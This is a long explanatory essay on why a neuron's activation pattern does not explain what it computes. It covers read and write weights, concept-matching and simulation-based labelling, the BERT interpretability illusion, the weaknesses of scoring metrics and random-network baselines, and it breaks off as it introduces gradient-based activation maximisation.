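# Why a neuron's activation pattern does not explain what the neuron computes

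## What a neuron does and what explaining it requires

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and outputs a single number, its activation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Engineers do not assign jobs to individual neurons, so researchers have to work out what a neuron does after training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this, both for neurons and for larger parts of networks.

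A common first step is to label a neuron by the inputs that make it fire. For example, a researcher runs a large body of text through a language model, collects the passages on which one neuron is most active, sees that nearly all of them mention US state capitals, and labels the neuron "state capitals". The label may be quite accurate, but it only describes when the neuron is active. Even a perfect description of that would not explain how the network produces the activity, what the neuron passes on, or what the rest of the network does with it.

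### The neuron as an equation

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each of its categories. Each layer passes its neurons' activations to the next. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a paper on labelling such neurons, writes $a_i^l(x)$ for the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ on image $x$, and treats it as the strength of the neuron's response. Running the network on a collection of images gives one activation per image for each neuron. A labelling method based on activations uses only these images and activations.

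Most language models use a different architecture, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens' vectors, while feed-forward (or MLP) layers process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score for each possible next token. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a unit of a feed-forward layer. GPT-2 medium, a small model by today's standards, has 98,304 of them.

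Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the equation for a whole feed-forward layer. For a single neuron it comes down to two steps:

$$a(x) = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{contribution to the residual stream} = a(x)\, w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream after a normalisation step. The read weights $w_{\text{in}}$ are a vector of the same length, and the dot product $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is large when the stream points in their direction. The constant $b$ shifts the threshold. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. ReLU, the simplest choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, and GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smooth variant. The layer then multiplies the activation by the write weights $w_{\text{out}}$ and adds the result to the residual stream, along with the contributions of its other neurons. Many descriptions leave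 $b$ out, and some models have none, in which case $a(x) = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$.

The activation depends on $w_{\text{in}}$ and on whatever earlier layers have put into $x$, but not on $w_{\text{out}}$. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the read weights determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the write weights determine its downstream effects. Training may well make the two vectors related, but researchers have to check this empirically, because nothing in the architecture forces a neuron that responds to French text to write anything to do with French.

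Many current language models use a slightly more complicated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the gated form found in the Llama and OLMo models (Gemma has a close variant), in which each neuron has two read vectors instead of one:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

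Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron adds its write vector to the residual stream in some contexts and subtracts it in others. A list of the inputs with the highest activations covers only one of these cases. Reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ changes the sign of every activation, which moves the inputs at the top of the list to the bottom, but the neuron's contribution and the network's behaviour stay the same.

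### Four questions

"What does this neuron do?" runs together four questions:

- Which inputs activate the neuron?
- How do the parts upstream of it, the ones that feed it, bring that activation about?
- What does it write?
- What do the parts downstream of it, the ones that use its output, do with what it writes?

The GPT-2 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues catalogue show how much descriptions of what a neuron does can differ. One neuron activates, to a good approximation, if and only if the previous token contains a comma. This is an input description, a label for what activates a neuron. It does not explain how information about the comma reaches the neuron. A feed-forward layer receives only its own token's vector, so some earlier attention layer must have copied that information from the previous token. Another neuron lowers the probability that the next token is a year (a whole number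 between 1700 and 2050). This is an output description, a label for what a neuron makes the model more or less likely to produce, and it does not specify the contexts in which the neuron is active. A third group of neurons controls how much a later attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) attends to the first token, which in effect switches the head on or off, so any description of their function has to mention that head.

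According to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a description of a component's functional role can give the cause of its activation or what happens after it activates, and should preferably give both. Much labelling work addresses only which inputs activate the neuron. Researchers inspect its top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset on which its activation is highest, or use activation maximisation, in which gradients guide the construction of an input that activates the neuron as strongly as possible (the resulting picture is a feature visualisation). To study the neuron's output, they can multiply its write weights by the model's output matrix and see which tokens it promotes or suppresses, a technique known as vocabulary projection. This captures the neuron's direct effect on the output but misses its effects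 through later layers.

### Correlational, causal and mechanistic claims

Some claims about neurons are correlational, meaning they describe which inputs or concepts a neuron's activation correlates with. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formalizes these claims for image networks. It defines a neuron as a function $f(x)$ from inputs to activation values and a concept as a function $c(x)$ from inputs to a probability between 0 and 1. Labelling the neuron then means searching a set of concepts for one with a high similarity $\mathrm{sim}(f, c)$. One common criterion is that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. Selectivity, which measures how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class or concept than to others, is also correlational. None of these quantities involves the write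 weights or the network's output.

In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron, now known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activation was a state-of-the-art predictor of whether the reviewer was pleased (recounted in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*). It is well established that the neuron tracks sentiment, but less certain that the network relies on it to predict characters. One later paper raised doubts about this, with results that Li and colleagues call unclear. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver illustrates the same gap between prediction and explanation with a barometer, which reliably predicts sunny weather but does not explain it.

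A causal claim about a neuron is that changing it changes something else. The two standard interventions are ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with zero, its average or a value from another input, and steering, which sets the activation to a chosen value while the model runs. Either can show that the neuron matters to a behaviour, but may not show exactly what it contributes. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which the researcher takes activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and inserts them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the output shifts from Paris towards Rome, the inserted component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment does not test for information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer must be a city.

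A mechanistic account of a neuron describes, step by step, how upstream parts produce its activation and how downstream parts turn that activation into behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this "explaining why by explaining how", a phrase borrowed from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, and makes it part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability.

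Confident conclusions tend to go wrong in the step from causal to mechanistic claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives cautionary examples from neuroscience. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing had upset circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song did not reveal the region's own function. Even knowing what several parts do does not settle how they depend on one another. When mice prepare a movement, a motor area in each hemisphere shows activity that predicts it. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern came back quickly, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not come back before the end of the delay preceding the movement. Either hemisphere could maintain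 the plan and restore it in the other. Neither recording the neurons' preferences nor any single ablation would have revealed that arrangement.

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. At a synapse, for instance, one nerve cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and so depolarise the next cell. If the stages are written as A → B → C, the explanation consists of the activities the arrows represent, and it is incomplete wherever nobody can name the activity. On this view, a part's function is its role within a mechanism, so nobody can determine it by examining the part in isolation. Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* made this idea a standard for neuroscience, holding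 that good explanations are those that describe mechanisms, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The book also proposed a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism of a behaviour, which Craver, Glennan and Povich restate in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Some change to the part's activity must change the behaviour of the whole, and some change to the behaviour of the whole must change the part's activity. Critics objected that it makes no sense to intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts, and Craver, Glennan and Povich now say that a component is something that lies causally between the behaviour's input and its output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies this approach to artificial networks, where researchers can alter the parts of a suspected mechanism one by one.

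By this standard, a neuron's label describes a correlation rather than a mechanism, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) expressly lists correlational patterns among the things that are not mechanisms. The wording of labels can hide this. Craver warns against "filler terms" such as "encode", "represent" and "process", which are harmless as placeholders for future work but give only an illusion of understanding once people forget that they are placeholders. "This neuron encodes state capitals" uses "encodes" in this way. The standard does not require every detail of a network with billions of weights. How complete an explanation must be depends on its purpose, and it only has to convey something about the machinery between input and output.

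### A neuron small enough to check by hand

Take a neuron with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which is 0 or 1 according to whether some feature is absent or present:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

If neither feature is present, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. If one is present, the sum is 0, and so is the output. The neuron outputs 1 only when both are present, so the label "both present" matches its activations exactly.

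Suppose three networks contain this neuron and differ only in its write weight, which is +2 in the first, 0 in the second and −2 in the third. On any given input, the neuron has the same activation in all three, and it correlates perfectly with "both present". The top-activating examples are the same, and a gradient search would return the same input, because neither procedure uses the write weight. Yet when both features are present, the neuron raises the output by 2 in the first network, has no effect in the second, and lowers the output by 2 in the third. Ablation distinguishes the three cases, because setting $h$ to zero on an input with both features lowers the output by 2, leaves it unchanged, or raises it by 2, respectively.

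Gurnee and colleagues looked for "universal" neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. They correlated neuron activations over 100 million tokens and found that 1 to 5% of neurons met their criterion. The activations of the three toy neurons would correlate perfectly, even though the neurons do opposite things. Matching activations alone therefore would not have shown that two models contain the same mechanism, but the study also examines the weights separately.

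Activations can also fail to show which inputs a neuron uses. Suppose the networks also receive a third input, $x_3$, which is 1 throughout the data exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. A neuron $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$ then has the same activations as $h$ on every example in the data.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Occurs in the data? | $h$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
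| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

Neuron $h$ combines two features, while $g$ copies one. No statistic computed on the four kinds of example in the data can distinguish them, however large the dataset. If $h$ and $g$ have the same write weight, ablation can't distinguish them either, because removing one has the same effect as removing the other on every example in the data. Setting $x_3$ independently of $x_1$ and $x_2$, as in the last two rows, does distinguish them.

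Real datasets contain many such coincidences. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A neuron in such a model that was labelled "fish" from its top examples might well respond to fingers. Li and colleagues guard against a related mistake. They say a network has learned an internal model of something only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same answer. With $x_3$ in the data, "both present" fails that test for both $h$ and $g$, because one coordinate of the input already contains it. Finding it in the hidden layer is therefore not evidence that the network computed it.

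If $h$ and $g$ agree on all the data, the difference between them does not matter for predicting activations on more data of the same kind, and the label is good enough. Craver argues that explanations are useful when conditions change, because they allow people to say how a system would behave under circumstances and interventions that have not occurred yet. A user creates such a circumstance by showing the network a fish on a plate.

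### When one neuron is not one thing

The toy neuron has a single clean label, but many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. This can work as long as few features are active at once. Some researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Others look for circuits, which are small sets of connected units that together account for a behaviour.

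Moving from neurons to SAE features may well produce cleaner labels, but it does not change what a label can establish, because an SAE feature also has an activation pattern and the same four questions arise about it. Sharkey and colleagues point out more generally that SAEs and related methods decompose the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms, but do not describe the mechanisms themselves, which consist of weights and nonlinearities.

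## Matching activations to concepts and reading the top examples

Researchers make activation-based labels in two main ways. Some start with a list of concepts, mark where each concept occurs in a dataset, and look for the concept whose occurrences best match the neuron's activity. Others start with the neuron, collect its top-activating examples, and ask a person or a language model what those examples have in common. Both methods produce an input description, which researchers can test by how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new inputs.

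### Scoring a neuron against labelled concepts

Network Dissection, a method for image networks that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a dataset with concept labels for individual pixels. The units it labels are the channels of a convolutional network. A channel applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it has an activation at each position rather than one for the whole image. The method counts a channel as active wherever its activation is among its highest 0.5%, and compares that area with the area each concept covers. If $A$ is the set of pixels where the channel is active and $C$ the set of pixels with the concept's label, the score is their intersection over union:

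$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

A channel active on exactly the pixels labelled "tree" would score 1 for "tree". One active on half of those pixels and nowhere else would score 0.5. Each channel's label is the concept for which it scores highest.

Many units do not match any single concept on the list, so Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical combinations, such as "water OR river AND (NOT blue)". In a 512-unit layer of an image network, only 42% of single-concept labels belonged to just one unit, compared with 97% of formulas of up to three concepts. The units may well be more specialised than single labels suggest, but there are far more formulas than concepts, so even quite similar units would rarely share a formula.

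Both methods reduce an activation to "active" or "not active", which throws away most of the neuron's range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, instead predict the activation itself, as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts:

$$s(x) = w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + w_2 P(c_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$, which comes from human labels or from a model trained on images and text. Oikarinen and Weng chose the concepts and weights by regression on 70% of the images and kept 20% for testing. One channel in the last block of the image classifier ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label based only on its top images would be "snow" and would miss the dogs. They also replaced channels' real activations with predicted ones and measured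 how much the classifier's performance changed. On that test, their weighted sums scored more than three times as high as labels from earlier methods.

The weighted sum fits the activations better than a one-word label does, but it too describes what the neuron responds to, not how it computes its response. It looks more like a mechanism than a label does because a neuron also computes a weighted sum. However, $w_1$ is a regression coefficient, not one of the network's weights, and the network need not contain any quantity corresponding to $P(\text{dog} \mid x)$.

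### Explain, simulate, score

A fixed list of concepts can miss whatever its compilers did not think of, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. The alternative is to let a language model write the description. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did this for every feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their three-step procedure used GPT-4 to write and test the descriptions.

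1. They ran about 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, together with the activations themselves, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then received the description and some new excerpts, without the real activations. It predicted how active the neuron would be at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
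3. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that one is an exact linear function of the other, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

The second step is called simulation, and the score is usually called a simulation score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of excerpts may hardly activate a given neuron. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), explains that the team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, for which they combined top-activating excerpts with random ones.

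OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 feed-forward neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. It adds that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. In layer 10 the average was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply in larger models. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, so better explainers might raise the scores somewhat. Asking GPT-4 to look for counterexamples and revise its descriptions did raise them.

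The same team also searched for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. They adjusted each direction to increase its score and reached an average score of 0.718 in layer 10. Because the search selects for high scores, this is evidence that such directions exist, but not that the model uses them.

For a stricter test, the team replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

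$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)),\; m(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu),\; m(x)\big)}$$

$m(x)$ is the model's next-token predictions on text $x$. $n = s(x)$ means that the simulated activation replaces the neuron's real one, and $n = \mu$ means that the neuron's average activation replaces it. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The test took a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

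This second score involves the network's output but provides very little information about what the neuron does there. If the simulated activations equal the real ones, the numerator is zero and the score is 1 for any write weights, as long as replacing the activation with its average has some effect. The formula gives errors more weight where they change the output, but the description being tested is still a description of inputs.

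OpenAI writes that its method explains a neuron's behaviour as a function of the input text and leaves out the neuron's downstream effects. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. OpenAI also did not try to explain the mechanisms that produce a neuron's activations, so it warns that even high-scoring descriptions could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, "since they are simply describing a correlation".

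Using one language model to test another creates a further difficulty. Feldhus and Kopf observe that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models to explain and simulate, because a single model might make the same error about a concept both times, which would make a wrong description look right. Even so, simulation became the standard test. Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that use it and only three that test descriptions by changing the unit's activation and looking at the output.

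### Why the top examples can all agree

Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, and a neuron fires on 95% of the inputs that contain it and 2% of those that don't. From these rates, the neuron seems to be a good detector. Over a million inputs, they give the following counts.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Concept absent | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
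| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

The neuron fires 29,300 times, and only 9,500 of those firings, about 32%, are on inputs that contain the concept. The rest are on inputs without it. The neuron fires on only 2% of those inputs, but they are 99 times as common.

The top examples may not show this. Suppose the neuron's activation is between 3 and 5 when it fires on the concept, with an average of 4, and between 0 and 2 when it fires on anything else, with an average of 1. Then the 9,500 highest activations all involve the concept. A researcher will find the concept in every example, whether they read the top twenty or the top nine thousand.

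Adding a few random examples helps only a little. In a random sample of 25 inputs, the neuron fires without the concept about 0.5 times on average, and the chance that it never does so is $0.9802^{25}$, or about 61%. So a test on 25 top examples and 25 random ones would more often than not contain no firing that contradicts the label.

The weaker firings might be noise that the rest of the network ignores, or they might matter. If this neuron is in a transformer, it adds $a(x)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream each time it fires. Its activations sum to 38,000 on inputs with the concept and 19,800 on inputs without it, so about a third of its total output goes into contexts that the label does not cover.

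Oikarinen and Weng made a similar measurement in a real network, ResNet-50. They set each channel to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in the ImageNet validation set. They then calculated how much of a channel's total impact came from the images that activated it most.

| Share of images, highest activations first | Average share of the channel's total impact |
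|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The top 100 images have between seven and eight times the impact of 100 typical images, but they are so few that they account for very little of the total. Some well-known labelling methods use only top images. MILAN uses the top 15, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. The measure counts an image's impact whether zeroing the channel helped or hurt, so some of the impact at low activations may be small, unsystematic disturbance. Still, a label based on 15 images cannot be assumed to hold for the other 99.97% of images.

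### One neuron, several datasets

The top examples also depend on the dataset they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this while looking for interpretable neurons in BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of that vector in the final layer, not feed-forward units, but the researchers read the top examples in the usual way.

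Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported events. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have confidently labeled the neuron, but the three datasets would have led to unrelated labels.

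To find out how often this happens, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. They then made sets of ten sentences and had two annotators look for patterns in each. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, others those for one of 33 random directions in the 768-dimensional space, and 29 sets contained random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

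| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real in the sense that random sentences seldom showed them. But they changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Directions picked at random also looked just as meaningful as neurons did, which is perhaps more troubling because there is no reason to think that BERT uses them.

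Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could tell from a sentence's vector which dataset it came from, so the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's space. The sentences furthest along a given direction will therefore be of different kinds in each dataset. The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the edge of a region are likely to resemble one another, whatever the direction. The third is that people are eager to find patterns. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another reported 1.6.

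The same study also found some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, 1.7% of neuron-word pairs would show a steady trend. Within single datasets, between 23% and 30% did. For 1.9% of pairs, the trend was steady in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. So BERT has directions along which particular words become more common across the four datasets, but top examples from one dataset are a poor way to find them.

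Using more varied data reduces the risk that a label describes the dataset rather than the neuron, but top examples still leave out the neuron's lower activations. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that predict a particular next token, gives two reasons why its labels may avoid the illusion. These neurons probably behave more consistently than those in BERT, and the prompts came from the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, at least two of which were represented among each neuron's top prompts. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

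### Which scores can expose a wrong label

Many of the scores that should reveal these labeling errors do not. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) collects 18 scoring methods from the literature and from standard statistics and expresses each as a function of two lists: the neuron's activation on each input and the concept's presence in each input.

They illustrate the problem with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires only on pets.

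| Label | Share of firings that fit the label | Share of inputs fitting the label that make the neuron fire | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking whether a label fits a neuron's top examples estimates the share of the neuron's firings that fit the label. This measure doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. For a neuron that fires on pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet", and "image" would score perfectly for every neuron. A second measure, the share of inputs matching the label that make the neuron fire, doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow, so "dog" and "cat" both score 1. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first measure recall and the second precision, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's firing. Anyone who treats the neuron as a detector of the concept would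 swap the two names, which often causes confusion.

Their two sanity checks generalise the example. The missing labels test randomly deletes half the occurrences of a neuron's correct concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random false occurrences until the concept appears twice as common, which imitates a label that is too broad. A usable scoring method should give a lower score after either change. They ran the tests on neurons from image and language models in eight settings, and on idealised neurons that match a concept exactly. A method passed if the score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test.

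Five of the 18 methods passed: ordinary (Pearson) correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. In the extra labels test, the share of firings that fit the label never fell. Ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of real neurons when the inputs were a random sample, but for only 60% when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. So top-and-random scoring, which Bills and colleagues used and later work on SAE features adopted, often gives the same score to a correct label and to one that is twice as broad as it should be.

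The main reason, they found, is that most of the failing methods cannot handle rare concepts. On idealised neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every method except the share of firings passed the extra labels test. The neuron in the million-input example fires on about 3%, and its scores vary greatly by measure. On 98% of inputs, the concept correctly predicts whether the neuron fires, but predicting that it never fires would be correct on 97%. The area under the ROC curve, another popular measure, is 0.965 out of 1, where 0.5 is chance, but the correlation is 0.55 and the IoU is 0.32.

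Other researchers have found the same weakness in the descriptions themselves. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) interprets a description as meaning that the neuron activates on all texts about the concept and on no others. By that standard, even the most confident GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates, and they did little better when the researchers intervened on the neurons. EleutherAI, an open research group, notes that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a description is too broad, and that the problem gets worse as features become rarer and more specific. A description such as "words about sport" needs testing on near misses, such as text about board games or dance, which are rare in a random sample.

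Doing this properly with human judges is expensive, which is probably why researchers have preferred to look at the top examples. Having three people label 50,000 images for one neuron and one description costs about $600, and evaluating a few thousand neurons could cost a million dollars. In the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) aimed for about $2.20 per neuron and description by using 180 images with three raters each, with an expected error of 20 to 25% in the estimated correlation.

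Oikarinen and colleagues note that passing both checks is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. The checks show only that a score can identify the label that best matches the activations.

### Accurate descriptions of an untrained network

A description can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to copies with random weights. They studied sparse autoencoder (SAE) features rather than neurons. For each trained model and each random copy, they trained SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe the features from their activations.

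Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions with a method related to simulation that takes less compute. The Llama model was given passages with certain tokens marked and predicted, from the description alone, whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. There were three kinds of random model. In the first, every weight was drawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained weights. The second kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output, and randomised the rest. The third was the model before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by a new random vector every time the token occurred.

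In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores also distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers, and in a study of models trained on chess games, SAEs recovered much more structure in trained networks than in random ones. So the overlap doesn't occur in every model, but it does occur in the sort of larger language model that researchers most want to understand.

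A plausible explanation is that a random network still processes the same word in roughly the same way each time. If "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector, random weights will turn it into another fairly consistent vector, and an SAE can learn a feature for it. The description "activates on the word Tuesday" is then correct, and the scoring model can easily apply it. When the control removes this consistency, the scores collapse. Heap and colleagues discuss more general versions of this idea, in which random networks preserve or even strengthen sparse structure in their input, but do not determine which is right.

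Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not reflect. For each feature, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, which suggests more abstract features. In random models it tended to be lower and did not increase with depth, so many features responded to only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have found learned features. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find such features in trained models.

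Like a trained neuron, a neuron with random read weights responds to some inputs more than to others, and someone could describe which. The description might be accurate even though training played no part in producing the pattern and the neuron's output contributes to useless predictions. Researchers can therefore use a random network to check whether a label reflects learning.

### What a perfect score leaves open

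Suppose a description avoids all of these problems and exactly predicts the activation of a neuron in a trained network, over its whole range, on a large random sample of varied text. This would establish which inputs activate the neuron, at least for text of that kind, but it would not answer the other three questions.

Even a description that holds for every possible input does not explain how the upstream parts produce the activation. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when the text is about a state capital. It may combine two signals from the residual stream, one for "city" and one for "seat of a state government", like the toy neuron $h$, or it may copy a combined signal from an earlier layer, like $g$. Unusual inputs could distinguish $h$ from $g$, but no input to the network will distinguish the two cases here if the earlier layer always combines the signals correctly. The difference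 lies in the read weights and in the layers before the neuron. This difference matters for repairing the network, because retraining the neuron would not fix a mistake made three layers earlier.

We also can't tell from a neuron's activations what it writes or how later components use its output. If OpenAI's full-stop neuron signals that a capital letter is coming, its write weights might directly raise the scores of capitalised tokens. If it adds to a count of sentences, its write weights would have little direct effect on the next token, and some later component would have to read the count.

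Researchers who use these methods can fairly reply that they often don't need the other answers, because a reliable correlate is enough for detection. Someone who wants to find the positive reviews in a large collection can use the sentiment neuron of Radford and colleagues whether or not the network relies on it. Even the neuron with the 32% figure would make a good detector. Its activation is above 2.5 on 95% of the inputs that contain the concept and never on the others, so a threshold of 2.5 would catch 95% of cases with no false alarms. Someone using the detector can ignore activations below that threshold, but the network's later layers receive the whole activation, and the label doesn't show whether they ignore the weaker values. The detector's reliability also depends on how closely the data used to label the neuron matches the data it is used on, which is where the labels for BERT's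 neuron 221 failed.

Labels are also useful for forming hypotheses. Nobody can study 307,200 neurons by hand, so a searchable list of rough descriptions helps researchers choose which to examine. Bills and colleagues credit team members with finding neurons for similes and for breaks in a pattern, in some cases by looking for neurons whose activity did not depend on the current token alone. A poor description does little harm at this stage, because a later experiment can reject it.

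Research on next-token neurons uses top examples to investigate what activates a neuron. According to Feldhus and Kopf, the researchers pick a neuron that promotes a particular token, such as "go", and collect the prompts that activate it most. They then identify the attention heads responsible for activating it on those prompts and ask GPT-4 to describe when each head is active. One head, for instance, was active when the prompt contained the phrase "come and go". In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, the researchers also found that ablating the heads associated with such neurons lowered the probability of the corresponding token.

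## Constructing inputs by gradient search

A neuron's top-activating examples can only come from the dataset, so they include its coincidences. If the top images all show a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the neuron responds to the bird or to the branch, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune point out in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). Activation maximisation avoids this problem by building an input from random noise, using gradients to change the noise a little at a time until the neuron is as active as possible.

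In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method because they were dissatisfied with top examples. A researcher has to decide how many examples to keep and work out what they have in common, and often only part of each input contributes to the activation.

### The search and its gradient

The usual objective is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

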